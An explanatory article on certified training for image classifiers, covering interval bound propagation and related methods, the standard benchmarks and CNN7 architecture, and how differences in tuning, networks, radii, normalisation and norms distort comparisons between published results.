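# Benchmarking and fair comparison of certified training methods

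## What certified training produces and what a results table reports

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. In ordinary classifiers, changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice can often make the network predict the wrong class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the network on altered images that an attack algorithm generates during training. Networks trained this way resist most known attacks, but a different attack might succeed, and verification programs can rarely rule this out in a reasonable time.

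Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) is a library and benchmark that runs the main methods under one protocol. It includes results for the same network trained in several ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reached 91.27% accuracy on unaltered test images, adversarial training 88.67%, and the best certified method at a small perturbation size 78.82%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) still treats this loss of accuracy as the field's open problem. Papers rank new methods by how well they balance accuracy against the number of images with a proof, using two or three percentages per method in a results table. Those percentages depend on the network, the test conditions and the tuning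 effort as well as the method.

### Local robustness and the three accuracies

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change an adversary may make to an input x with correct label y. Most work on certified training measures this change in the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. The allowed inputs then form a box around x, called a norm ball, in which each pixel value may move by up to ε in either direction. The network is locally robust at x if it predicts y for every input in the ball.

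The logit margin turns this into a question about one number. For an input x′ in the ball, the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write local robustness as the sign of

min over x′ in the ball, min over i ≠ y, of f(x′)[y] − f(x′)[i]

where f(x′)[i] is the logit of class i. If this minimum is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier settles for a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves robustness, while a negative one leaves the case open, since the true margin may still be positive. A complete verifier would settle every case given unlimited time, usually by branch and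 bound, which splits a hard problem into easier ones.

Natural accuracy, also called clean or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Some papers report error rates instead, where a verified error of 40% means a certified accuracy of 60%.

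What a user would want to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which the network really is locally robust. Nobody can usually compute it, but the measured numbers enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

The left-hand inequality holds because a sound verifier certifies only robust images, though it may fail to certify some robust images because its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time. The right-hand inequality holds because a successful attack must find a misclassified input inside the ball, and a robust image has none. A non-robust image may also survive if the attack misses the misclassified inputs.

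*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a perturbation that the standard attack missed. That attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls the result back into the ball. After PGD had run for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the network still classified a handwritten eight correctly. An exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

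The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy can be very wide. In CTBench, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has an adversarial accuracy of 72.41% at a radius of 2/255 but a certified accuracy of about zero, because the verifier proved robustness for none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The verifier's failure to prove robustness is not evidence that the network is fragile.

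### Interval bound propagation on a small network

The cheapest incomplete verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Mao and colleagues illustrate it in CTBench with a network of two inputs and one output,

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose both inputs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y never falls below zero.

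1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, the value lies between 0 and 2.
3. Subtracting it from 2 gives an output between 0 and 2.

So y ≥ 0 for every allowed input. The bound is also exact here, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y = 0.

For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, IBP represents each box by its centre μ and half-width r. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of each interval. The whole computation requires about as much compute as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is practical to run at every training step.

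IBP's bounds are loose because it treats neurons as if they varied independently. Let one neuron compute a = x₁ + x₂ and another b = x₁ − x₂, with the same inputs as before. Each lies between −2 and 2, so IBP bounds a + b between −4 and 4. But a + b is just 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) give an example of a small two-input network that is robust but that IBP cannot certify for this reason. The wrong class's logit is always at least 0.3 below the right one's, but IBP can only prove that it is at most 0.6 above. The errors compound in deep networks, where the same researchers found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the boxes by a factor of between 10 and 100, and that the ReLU layers reverse only part of this widening.

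### How the methods build their training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. For robustness the natural target is the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in the ball, but computing it is as hard as exact verification. Two substitutes are the adversarial loss, computed at an input found by an attack, and the verified loss, computed from a verifier's bounds on the logit margins. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) states their order: adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss. The methods in most results tables differ mainly in where their training loss falls between the adversarial and verified losses. Each has at least one trade-off parameter, a setting that shifts the result between natural and certified accuracy.

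IBP training takes the lower bound for the correct class's logit and the upper bound for every other class, and computes the usual classification loss on this pessimistic set of logits. Gowal and colleagues mix in the loss on the unperturbed image with a weight κ, which starts at 1 and falls to one half. Meanwhile, the perturbation radius grows from zero to its final value. Without this phase, called ramp-up, the bounds are too loose for training to work. Later versions of IBP training mostly drop the κ schedule and rely on a special initialisation and regularisation. Training with IBP usually gives better results than training with tighter verifiers, which Müller and colleagues attribute to the harder optimisation problems that tight bounds create. The network also adapts to the verifier. On one of Gowal and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits, IBP alone gave a verified error of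 8.21%, and a near-exhaustive solver only brought it down to 8.05%. This adaptation restricts what the network can learn, which lowers natural accuracy.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which tightens the bounds early in training, when IBP is loosest. It runs IBP to bound the intermediate neurons, then works backwards from the output, bounding each ReLU that could be either on or off with one straight line above the function and one below. In the small network above, the upper line for ReLU(s) with s between −2 and 2 is s/2 + 1, which gives y ≥ 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 and again a minimum of 0. This bound is no tighter than IBP's, which was already exact, but in deeper networks the lines preserve some of the dependence on shared inputs that intervals discard. The loss combines the two lower bounds on the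 margin, with weight β on the CROWN-IBP bound and 1 − β on the IBP bound, and keeps κ as the weight on the natural loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ending the schedule with κ = 0.5 instead of keeping κ = 0 throughout raised natural accuracy from 45.98% to 54.53% and lowered certified accuracy from 33.06% to 30.45%.

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ball. It runs a PGD attack to find an adversarial input, places a box of radius λε around it, and moves the box just far enough to fit inside the ball. The trade-off parameter λ is the ratio of the box's radius to the ball's. In the small network, the ball has centre (0, 0) and radius 1, and a successful attack ends at (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, the box moves to the centre (0.9, 0.9), each input ranges from 0.8 to 1, and IBP gives an output between 0 and 0.4. The box still contains the worst input,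 but the output range is a fifth as wide as it is for the whole ball. As λ approaches 0, the method becomes adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is IBP training. For intermediate values, the loss may lie below the true worst-case loss, so papers call the method unsound, but the term applies only to the training loss. The certificates are as valid as those of any other network, because the verifier runs after training and verifies each image from scratch.

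*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which splits the network in two. TAPS runs IBP on the full ball through the first layers, which gives a box of possible intermediate values, and then uses an attack to search that box for the values that do most damage in the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. One trade-off parameter is where the network is split. If no ReLU layers are left to the attack, TAPS is plain IBP. The full loss is the TAPS loss multiplied by the IBP loss, and another trade-off parameter weights the TAPS part of the gradient. Raising this weight from 5 to 10 on handwritten digits at radius 0.3 increased natural accuracy from 97.94% to 98.25% and reduced certified accuracy from 93.62% to 93.02%. STAPS replaces the full ball in TAPS with SABR's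 small box, so it also has SABR's λ as a parameter.

MTL-IBP is the simplest of the newer methods. De Palma and colleagues compute the loss at an attack point and the IBP loss over the whole ball, and add them with weights:

loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss

Like λ in SABR, the trade-off parameter α ranges from pure adversarial training at 0 to pure IBP training at 1. Good values depend heavily on the radius. CTBench chose 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, consistent with De Palma and colleagues' observation that larger perturbations, where branch and bound is less effective, need a larger share of IBP. CTBench writes τ for this α, while Kaulen and colleagues use τ for SABR's λ.

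### One row of a results table

The main CTBench table lists MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a natural accuracy of 78.82%, a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an adversarial accuracy of 67.69%. Of the 10,000 unperturbed test images, the network classifies 7,882 correctly. For 1,113 of these, an attack found an allowed perturbation that changes the prediction. The verifier proved another 6,441 robust. For the remaining 328, the attack found no such perturbation and the verifier did not complete a proof, so the true robust accuracy is between 64.41% and 67.69%.

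None of this is a property of MTL-IBP alone. The appendix to CTBench lists the choices that produced the row:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Network | CNN7, with seven convolutional and linear layers, batch normalisation and over 10 million parameters |
| Radius | 2/255 for testing and for the IBP loss; twice that for the attack during training |
| Schedule | 160 epochs (passes through the training data), with learning-rate cuts at epochs 120 and 140 |
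| Tuning | A search over set values, which chose α = 0.01, a weight of 0.9 on the robust loss against 0.1 on the natural loss, and an L1 penalty on the weights of 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Verifier | IBP and CROWN-IBP first, then the complete verifier MN-BaB on the images they leave open |
| Time limit | 1,000 seconds per image |
| Random seed | One fixed seed |

The aim of the tuning matters as much as its thoroughness. Mao and colleagues tuned CTBench for certified accuracy and treated any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. De Palma and colleagues had published 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy for the same method, dataset and radius. The CTBench network is 1.17 points better on certified accuracy but 1.29 points worse on natural accuracy. Neither result is better on both measures, but a reader who looks only at certified accuracy will see progress.

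The random seed also matters when methods are close. Over three seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. STAPS, in the row above, has 64.21%, which is 0.20 points below MTL-IBP's 64.41%, or about half that standard deviation.

### Why papers quote their rivals' numbers

Only some of the rows in a typical table come from the paper's own experiments. Müller and colleagues ran SABR and copied the results for the other methods from earlier publications, and the papers that introduced TAPS and MTL-IBP did much the same. The main reason is the computing time that reruns take. For the MTL-IBP row above, training took about 10 hours on one GPU and certification took about 75. The times that CTBench lists for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP at this radius add up to roughly 16 days, with one seed and one configuration per method. A fair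 rerun would also have to tune every rival method, and by Kaulen and colleagues' count the CTBench search needed up to 250 evaluations.

Quoting a rival method's published number can also be fairer than rerunning it, because that number is the best its inventors could achieve, whereas a careless rerun may understate the method's performance. Reruns are also hard to get right. Mao and colleagues report that the published hyperparameters rarely reproduce the published figure, even with the original code, partly because earlier papers reported the best of three seeds.

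A copied number reflects the conditions under which it was measured. Both the SABR and the TAPS papers list IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with 66.84% natural and 52.85% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues, who took the best published result for each method on any architecture, list it with 68.06% and 56.18%, from a network twice as wide as their own. Using the second result raises the baseline's certified accuracy by more than three points and shrinks a new method's margin over it by the same amount, even though neither algorithm's loss has changed.

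Published papers sometimes don't show the difference. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 68.44% for IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues learned by writing to them that this run had used an additional PGD loss, and that IBP training without it gave 73.52% under the same verifier. The best CROWN-IBP network had a verified error of 66.94%, which improves on the published figure by 1.5 points and on the comparable one by 6.6 points.

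## The standard datasets and network architectures

Most papers on certified training for the L-infinity norm report results on some or all of the same six benchmarks, each of which combines a dataset with a perturbation radius. MNIST contains handwritten digits. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 contain pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

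| Benchmark | Image size | Classes | Test images | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | 99.16% | 98.52% | TAPS | Mao and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | 98.52% | 94.00% | IBP | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | 81.55% | 64.60% | CC-Dist | De Palma |
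| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | 54.87% | 35.55% | CC-Dist variant | De Palma |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 10,000 | 39.75% | 30.67% | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 | 50,000 | 28.62% | 14.12% | CC-Dist | De Palma |

Each row gives the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks in the tables of these three studies from 2025 and 2026, with the corresponding natural accuracy. The ImageNet64 figures are means over six training runs, and each of the other rows is for a single network. CC-Dist is De Palma's own method. Its loss is similar to that of MTL-IBP, but adds a penalty when the network's internal activations differ from those of an adversarially trained network.

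Some networks with slightly lower certified accuracy have clearly higher natural accuracy. On TinyImageNet, for example, one of De Palma's other methods averages 44.19% natural and 27.02% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy, far higher than any ReLU network, and 54.84% natural accuracy. SortNet's architecture limits how fast its outputs can change.

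### CNN7

All six results in the table use the same network design, CNN7, which has five convolutional layers followed by two linear ones. Each convolutional layer slides 3 × 3 pixel filters across its input. A stride of 2 halves the height and width of the output.

| Layer | Type | Output for a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution, 64 filters, stride 1 | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| 2 | Convolution, 64 filters, stride 1 | 32 × 32 × 64 |
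| 3 | Convolution, 128 filters, stride 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| 4 | Convolution, 128 filters, stride 1 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| 5 | Convolution, 128 filters, stride 1 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| 6 | Linear, 512 neurons | 512 |
| 7 | Linear, one neuron per class | 10 |

Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) and a ReLU follow every layer except the last. Layer 6 connects 32,768 values to 512 neurons and holds nearly all the weights, about 16.8 million. The five convolutional layers together have roughly 0.4 million. On TinyImageNet, layer 6 has four times as many inputs and about 67 million weights. For ImageNet64, De Palma doubled layer 6 to 1,024 neurons so that it would have more neurons than there are classes.

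Researchers already used seven-layer networks of this kind, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added BatchNorm throughout. BatchNorm rescales each neuron's values to a stable mean and variance over the current batch of training images. Shi and colleagues had noticed that IBP training tends to switch neurons off permanently. A neuron whose ReLU returns zero for every allowed input has an interval of zero width, so it doesn't loosen the bounds, but it also doesn't help classification. BatchNorm shifts the intervals towards zero before the ReLU, which keeps more neurons active.

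Earlier networks had BatchNorm in only some layers or none, and usually not in the hidden linear layer. With plain IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues' network averaged 30.57% certified accuracy without BatchNorm, 30.79% with it in the convolutional layers only, and 32.99% with it in the hidden linear layer as well. Natural accuracy barely changed with the first addition and rose by 3.4 points with the second. A new weight initialisation and two regularisers then brought the network to 48.28% natural and 34.42% certified accuracy.

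Shi and colleagues also trained Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, which have shortcut connections between layers and usually do better than plain convolutional networks in ordinary image classification. Neither had an advantage in certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wide-ResNet averaged 34.09% certified accuracy and ResNeXt 33.09%, both below CNN7. The SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and CTBench papers then adopted CNN7, and Kaulen and colleagues call it the de facto standard.

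Verifier support is another reason to use CNN7. When De Palma tried CC-Dist on PreActResNet18, another network with shortcut connections, the branch-and-bound program used for the main results did not support that network. De Palma had to use CROWN, an incomplete verifier that passes linear bounds through the network, and obtained a certified accuracy of 53.63% at 2/255. Comparing this with CNN7's 64.60% would mostly show the difference between the two verifiers.

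### Older results on other networks

Papers from before 2021 used a variety of networks, and later tables often list their results next to CNN7 results. For example, CTBench quotes CROWN-IBP's published 71.52% natural and 53.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 beside its own 67.60% and 57.11%. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the published result came from a different architecture and a longer training schedule, without Shi and colleagues' improvements. The benchmarks also differ in places. Shi and colleagues reported MNIST mainly at a radius of 0.4, so the table above has no comparable figures.

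COLT and IBP-R, two methods that build on adversarial training, originally used a four-layer convolutional network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) reports that SABR trained on that network reaches 75.6% natural and 57.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On CNN7, SABR reaches 79.24% and 62.84%, so the choice of network changes certified accuracy by about five points.

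The choice of network may even change the ranking of methods. On the small four-layer network, IBP-R's published certified accuracy of 62.0% is well above SABR's 57.7%, but on CNN7, SABR's 62.84% is above IBP-R's 60.87%. Part of this reversal probably has other causes, since IBP-R had been tuned for the small network, and the verifier had only 200 seconds per image for SABR on that network, compared with 1,000 on CNN7. Still, a table that takes IBP-R's result from the small network and SABR's from CNN7 makes the two methods look almost equal.

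### Width and depth

The same study also explains why networks for IBP training should be wide rather than deep. It measures IBP's tightness as the width of the smallest box containing all reachable outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the earlier example, where a + b stays between −2 and 2 but IBP gives −4 to 4, the tightness is 0.5.

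For a network of linear layers without ReLUs, with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and an input box of half-width ε in every coordinate, the two half-widths are

smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

In the smallest box, positive and negative terms can cancel before the absolute value is taken. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, so it loses this cancellation. Mao and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with random initial weights and d hidden neurons has an expected tightness of about √(π/2d), which is 0.056 for d = 500. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the tightness. Depth reduces tightness far more, because each additional pair of layers multiplies it by another such factor. For a seven-layer network with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the initial tightness is at most 0.056³, or less than 0.0002.

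IBP training has to make up for this by restricting the weights, and the restriction uses up some of the network's capacity. Experiments with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fit this account. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers and counted how many training images IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. When they varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard, the share kept rising, though by less and less. These counts describe how well the networks fit their training data. On test images, doubling the width had smaller effects:

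| CIFAR-10 radius | Method | CNN7: natural / certified | Double width: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% |

Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but their figures contain one exception, a 0.19-point drop for IBP at 8/255.

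At radius 2/255, extra width alone raised certified accuracy by between 0.33 and 1.16 points, about as much as new methods have. By De Palma's count, SABR improved on the best earlier certified accuracy at this radius by 0.87 points, CC-IBP (the method that CC-Dist extends) by 0.50 and STAPS by 0.14.

Kaulen and colleagues tested in 2026 whether the wide network is best at every balance of natural and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they searched automatically for the Pareto fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP across several networks. These were CNN5 (three convolutional and two linear layers), the deeper CNN9, and CNN7 with half, exactly or twice the standard number of filters. Wide CNN7 did very well throughout, but every method's front also included other networks. More than half of SABR's front consisted of standard CNN7 networks, especially where certified accuracy was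 high. MTL-IBP's front included three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5, CROWN-IBP's included one CNN5, and IBP's included one standard CNN7.

Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because they gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image. A short limit may favour small networks, since branch and bound gets further on them in the same time. Their hardware could process 1,024 subproblems at once for CNN5 and standard CNN7 but only 512 for wide CNN7 and CNN9. With more time, the wide network might make up more of the front.

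### Which benchmarks still separate methods

CTBench trained CNN7 networks with six certified training methods under one protocol, so its results show how much the methods differ on each benchmark. The last column below gives the higher adversarial accuracy of two adversarially trained CNN7 networks, a rough guide to how much robustness the architecture can achieve.

| Benchmark | Certified accuracy, six methods | Natural accuracy, six methods | Adversarial accuracy after adversarial training |
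|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.21–98.52% | 98.87–99.18% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.64–93.95% | 98.48–98.74% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99–64.41% | 67.49–78.82% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.59–35.41% | 48.25–54.28% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82–27.73% | 26.77–35.97% | 33.16% |

MNIST hardly separates the methods any more. At either radius, the best and worst of the six differ by 31 test images out of 10,000. At 0.1, a better verifier could also prove almost nothing more, since each network's certified accuracy is within 0.07 points of its adversarial accuracy.

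The separate search by Kaulen and colleagues produced similar results at 0.3. Their tuned networks reached 93.89 to 94.00% certified accuracy with IBP, 93.73% with MTL-IBP and 93.43 to 93.55% with SABR, which offset its lower certified accuracy with slightly higher natural accuracy. Only CROWN-IBP was slightly worse on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached a performance barrier on this benchmark and advise caution about small reported advances. They limited verification to 300 seconds, so longer runs might raise these figures slightly.

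Older comparisons on MNIST differ from recent ones mainly because their IBP baseline was weak. At a perturbation radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for TAPS, an apparent gain of half a point. With tuning, plain IBP now exceeds both figures.

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 barely separates most methods by certified accuracy. Five of the six methods in CTBench score between 35.11% and 35.41%, and CROWN-IBP scores 32.59%, which rises to 34.41% in Kaulen and colleagues' search. Most of the remaining difference is in natural accuracy. The methods seem to have stalled at the same level, but results from adversarially trained networks and SortNet show that, unlike on MNIST, they are not close to an obvious ceiling. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet still separate methods clearly, and on both, IBP's certified accuracy is about eight points below MTL-IBP's.

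Certified accuracy on ImageNet64 also varies widely, from 6.13% for IBP to about 14% for CC-Dist, but these figures come from different papers with different amounts of tuning. De Palma found that lowering CC-IBP's trade-off parameter from 0.05 to 0.005 alone improved both natural and certified accuracy. Neither CTBench nor Kaulen and colleagues included ImageNet64. De Palma's training took up to about four days per network and verification about twelve, which limited the experiments on this dataset to CC-IBP and CC-Dist.

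### What small images leave untested

The largest images in these benchmarks have 64 × 64 pixels, while ordinary ImageNet classifiers usually take 224 × 224, about twelve times as many. Memory is one obstacle to using larger images. When verifying CNN7, Kaulen and colleagues could fit 1,024 subproblems in memory at a time on CIFAR-10, but only 16 on TinyImageNet. All six benchmarks also use a single label per image and allow each pixel to change independently. Kaulen and colleagues mention advisory systems for unmanned aircraft as a reason to want guarantees, and warn that their findings may not hold for other data or kinds of perturbation.

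The ranking of methods can change even between these benchmarks. SortNet has the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it reaches only 56.94% at 2/255, almost eight points below CC-Dist, and 18.18% on TinyImageNet. There is little reason to expect a ranking on small images to hold on large ones.

Relying on CNN7 also understates how much natural accuracy is lost in exchange for a certificate. On TinyImageNet, CNN7 reaches only 47.96% natural accuracy after ordinary training, so a certified network with 44% appears to lose little. But a user who did not need a proof could choose a stronger network. De Palma trained PreActResNet18 adversarially on the same data and obtained 50.90% natural accuracy, against 47.18% for an adversarially trained CNN7, as well as better robustness to attacks. Certified training has not yet been able to benefit from the stronger network. When De Palma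 used it instead of a CNN7 to guide the training of a CNN7 with CC-Dist, the result was worse on both measures, although the larger network had trained for only 30 epochs instead of 100.

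## Perturbation radii, norms and input scaling

Two papers can both report certified accuracy "at 2/255" and still have tested different sets of inputs, because a radius has a definite meaning only when the norm and the scale of the inputs are also specified. The radius used in training often differs from the one used in testing.

On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 is about 0.0078. MNIST radii use the same scale but are much larger, and papers write them as decimals. A radius of 0.3 is 76.5/255.

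### Normalised inputs

Many networks don't receive pixel values directly. The code first subtracts each colour channel's mean over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Mao and colleagues normalise the inputs for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet but not for MNIST. Subtracting the mean moves the ball of allowed inputs without changing its size. Dividing by the standard deviation σ stretches it, so a radius of ε in pixels becomes ε/σ on the normalised scale. The red channel of CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.247, so a radius of 2/255 becomes about 0.032. The blue channel has a standard deviation of about 0.262, so the same radius becomes 0.030. The code therefore needs a separate radius for each channel.

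If the code applies 2/255 directly to the normalised inputs, a red value can change by only 2/255 × 0.247, or about 0.5/255 in pixel units. The verifier will still produce valid proofs, but for a ball about a quarter of the stated width. The same mistake at 8/255 reduces the radius to just under 2/255. In CTBench, the best certified accuracy is 29 points higher at 2/255 than at 8/255, so making this mistake in both training and testing could inflate the certified accuracy reported at 8/255 by about that much.

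Normalisation also rescales certificates based on a network's Lipschitz constant, a bound K on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the certificate for a two-class network that decides by the sign of its output f(x). Changing the prediction requires the output to move by at least |f(x)|, so no input within a distance of |f(x)|/K of x can change it. If K is 1 on normalised inputs, it is 1/σ in pixels, where σ is the standard deviation used for normalisation, because a pixel change of size δ reaches the network as δ/σ. For a standard deviation of 0.247, the constant is about 4 in pixels. Certified radii shrink by the same factor, so 36/255 on the normalised scale is about 9/255 in pixels. When the channels have different standard deviations, the safe conversion uses the smallest, because a perturbation may fall entirely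 within that channel.

Treating normalisation as the network's first layer avoids both problems and keeps the radius in pixel units. The layer is linear, so interval bounds and Lipschitz constants pass through it as usual.

### Clipping to valid pixel values

The perturbation interval around a very dark or very bright pixel extends beyond the valid range of pixel values. Gowal and colleagues write the starting interval for IBP as x − ε to x + ε, which for a black MNIST pixel at radius 0.3 is −0.3 to 0.3. Clipping to valid values leaves 0 to 0.3, half the width. Much of an MNIST image is black background, so clipping can tighten the bounds considerably. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it affects only the two lowest and two highest pixel values.

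A proof for the unclipped ball also covers the clipped one, so a verifier that doesn't clip gives valid certificates but may certify fewer images. An attack that doesn't clip may succeed with an input that isn't a valid image. If only the verifier clips, adversarial accuracy can fall below certified accuracy because the two are measured over different sets of inputs.

Normalisation also changes the clipping limits. The red channel in CIFAR-10 has a mean of about 0.491, and its valid values run from roughly −2.0 to 2.1 after normalisation. Clipping these values to between 0 and 1 would discard about three quarters of the valid range.

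### Converting between norms

The L2 norm measures a perturbation by its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity box of radius ε has its corners where every value changes by ε. With d input values, a corner lies at an L2 distance of

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

An L2 ball contains an L-infinity box only if it reaches the box's corners, so an L2 certificate of radius r guarantees L-infinity robustness only up to radius r/√d, where d is the number of input values. In the other direction, an L2 perturbation can change a single input value by its full length, so an L-infinity certificate of radius ε guarantees an L2 radius of only ε.

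A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an L2 ball must have a radius √3,072, or about 55.4, times as large as that of the L-infinity ball it contains. An L2 radius of 36/255, which is common in work on Lipschitz-constrained networks, therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.65/255, less than one step in an 8-bit pixel value. Covering the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 would take an L2 radius of about 1.74. An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of just 8/255. The network may well be robust beyond these guaranteed radii, but the certificates don't prove it.

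The geometry also makes it harder to use bound propagation for L2. An L2 ball of radius 1 allows any single pixel to go from black to white, so the smallest box around the ball covers every possible image. Mao and colleagues give this as a reason for limiting CTBench to L-infinity. Zhang and colleagues mention that one can avoid the box by bounding the first layer's neurons directly from the L2 ball and using intervals only after that. For a neuron with weights w, the half-width is then ε times the L2 norm of w, instead of ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The later layers still lose precision as they do in ordinary IBP.

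### Where 36/255 comes from

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, wanted L2 radii that would be comparable to the L-infinity radii in their main experiments. They chose L2 balls with approximately the same volume as the L-infinity balls, using the conversion

ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞

They describe this as an overapproximation within a constant factor. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) gives the exact factor as (2/√π) × Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d), where Γ is the gamma function. For images of this size, the exact factor is about 14% smaller than the approximation.

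| Dataset | L-infinity radius | L2 radius used by Wong and colleagues | Their formula, with every input value counted | Exact equal-volume radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | 62.5/255 | 53.7/255 |

The MNIST radius follows from the formula with d = 784. The CIFAR-10 radius follows from it with d = 1,024, which gives 36.1/255, but not with d = 3,072. Since 1,024 is the number of pixel positions in the image, the calculation seems to have left out the three colour channels. The resulting radius is 16% larger than the exact equal-volume radius for MNIST and a third smaller for CIFAR-10.

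This makes CIFAR-10 look easy next to MNIST. At these L2 radii, Wong and colleagues report verified errors for single networks of 55 to 56% on MNIST and 48 to 54% on CIFAR-10. For L-infinity, Zhang and colleagues list the same method with 3.67% on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The mismatched radii probably explain part of the reversal, but measuring how much would require a rerun at corrected radii.

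Wong and colleagues checked the MNIST radius of 1.58 and found that any two digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart in L2 distance, so balls of that radius around them don't overlap. If balls around images of different classes overlapped, no classifier could be robust on both.

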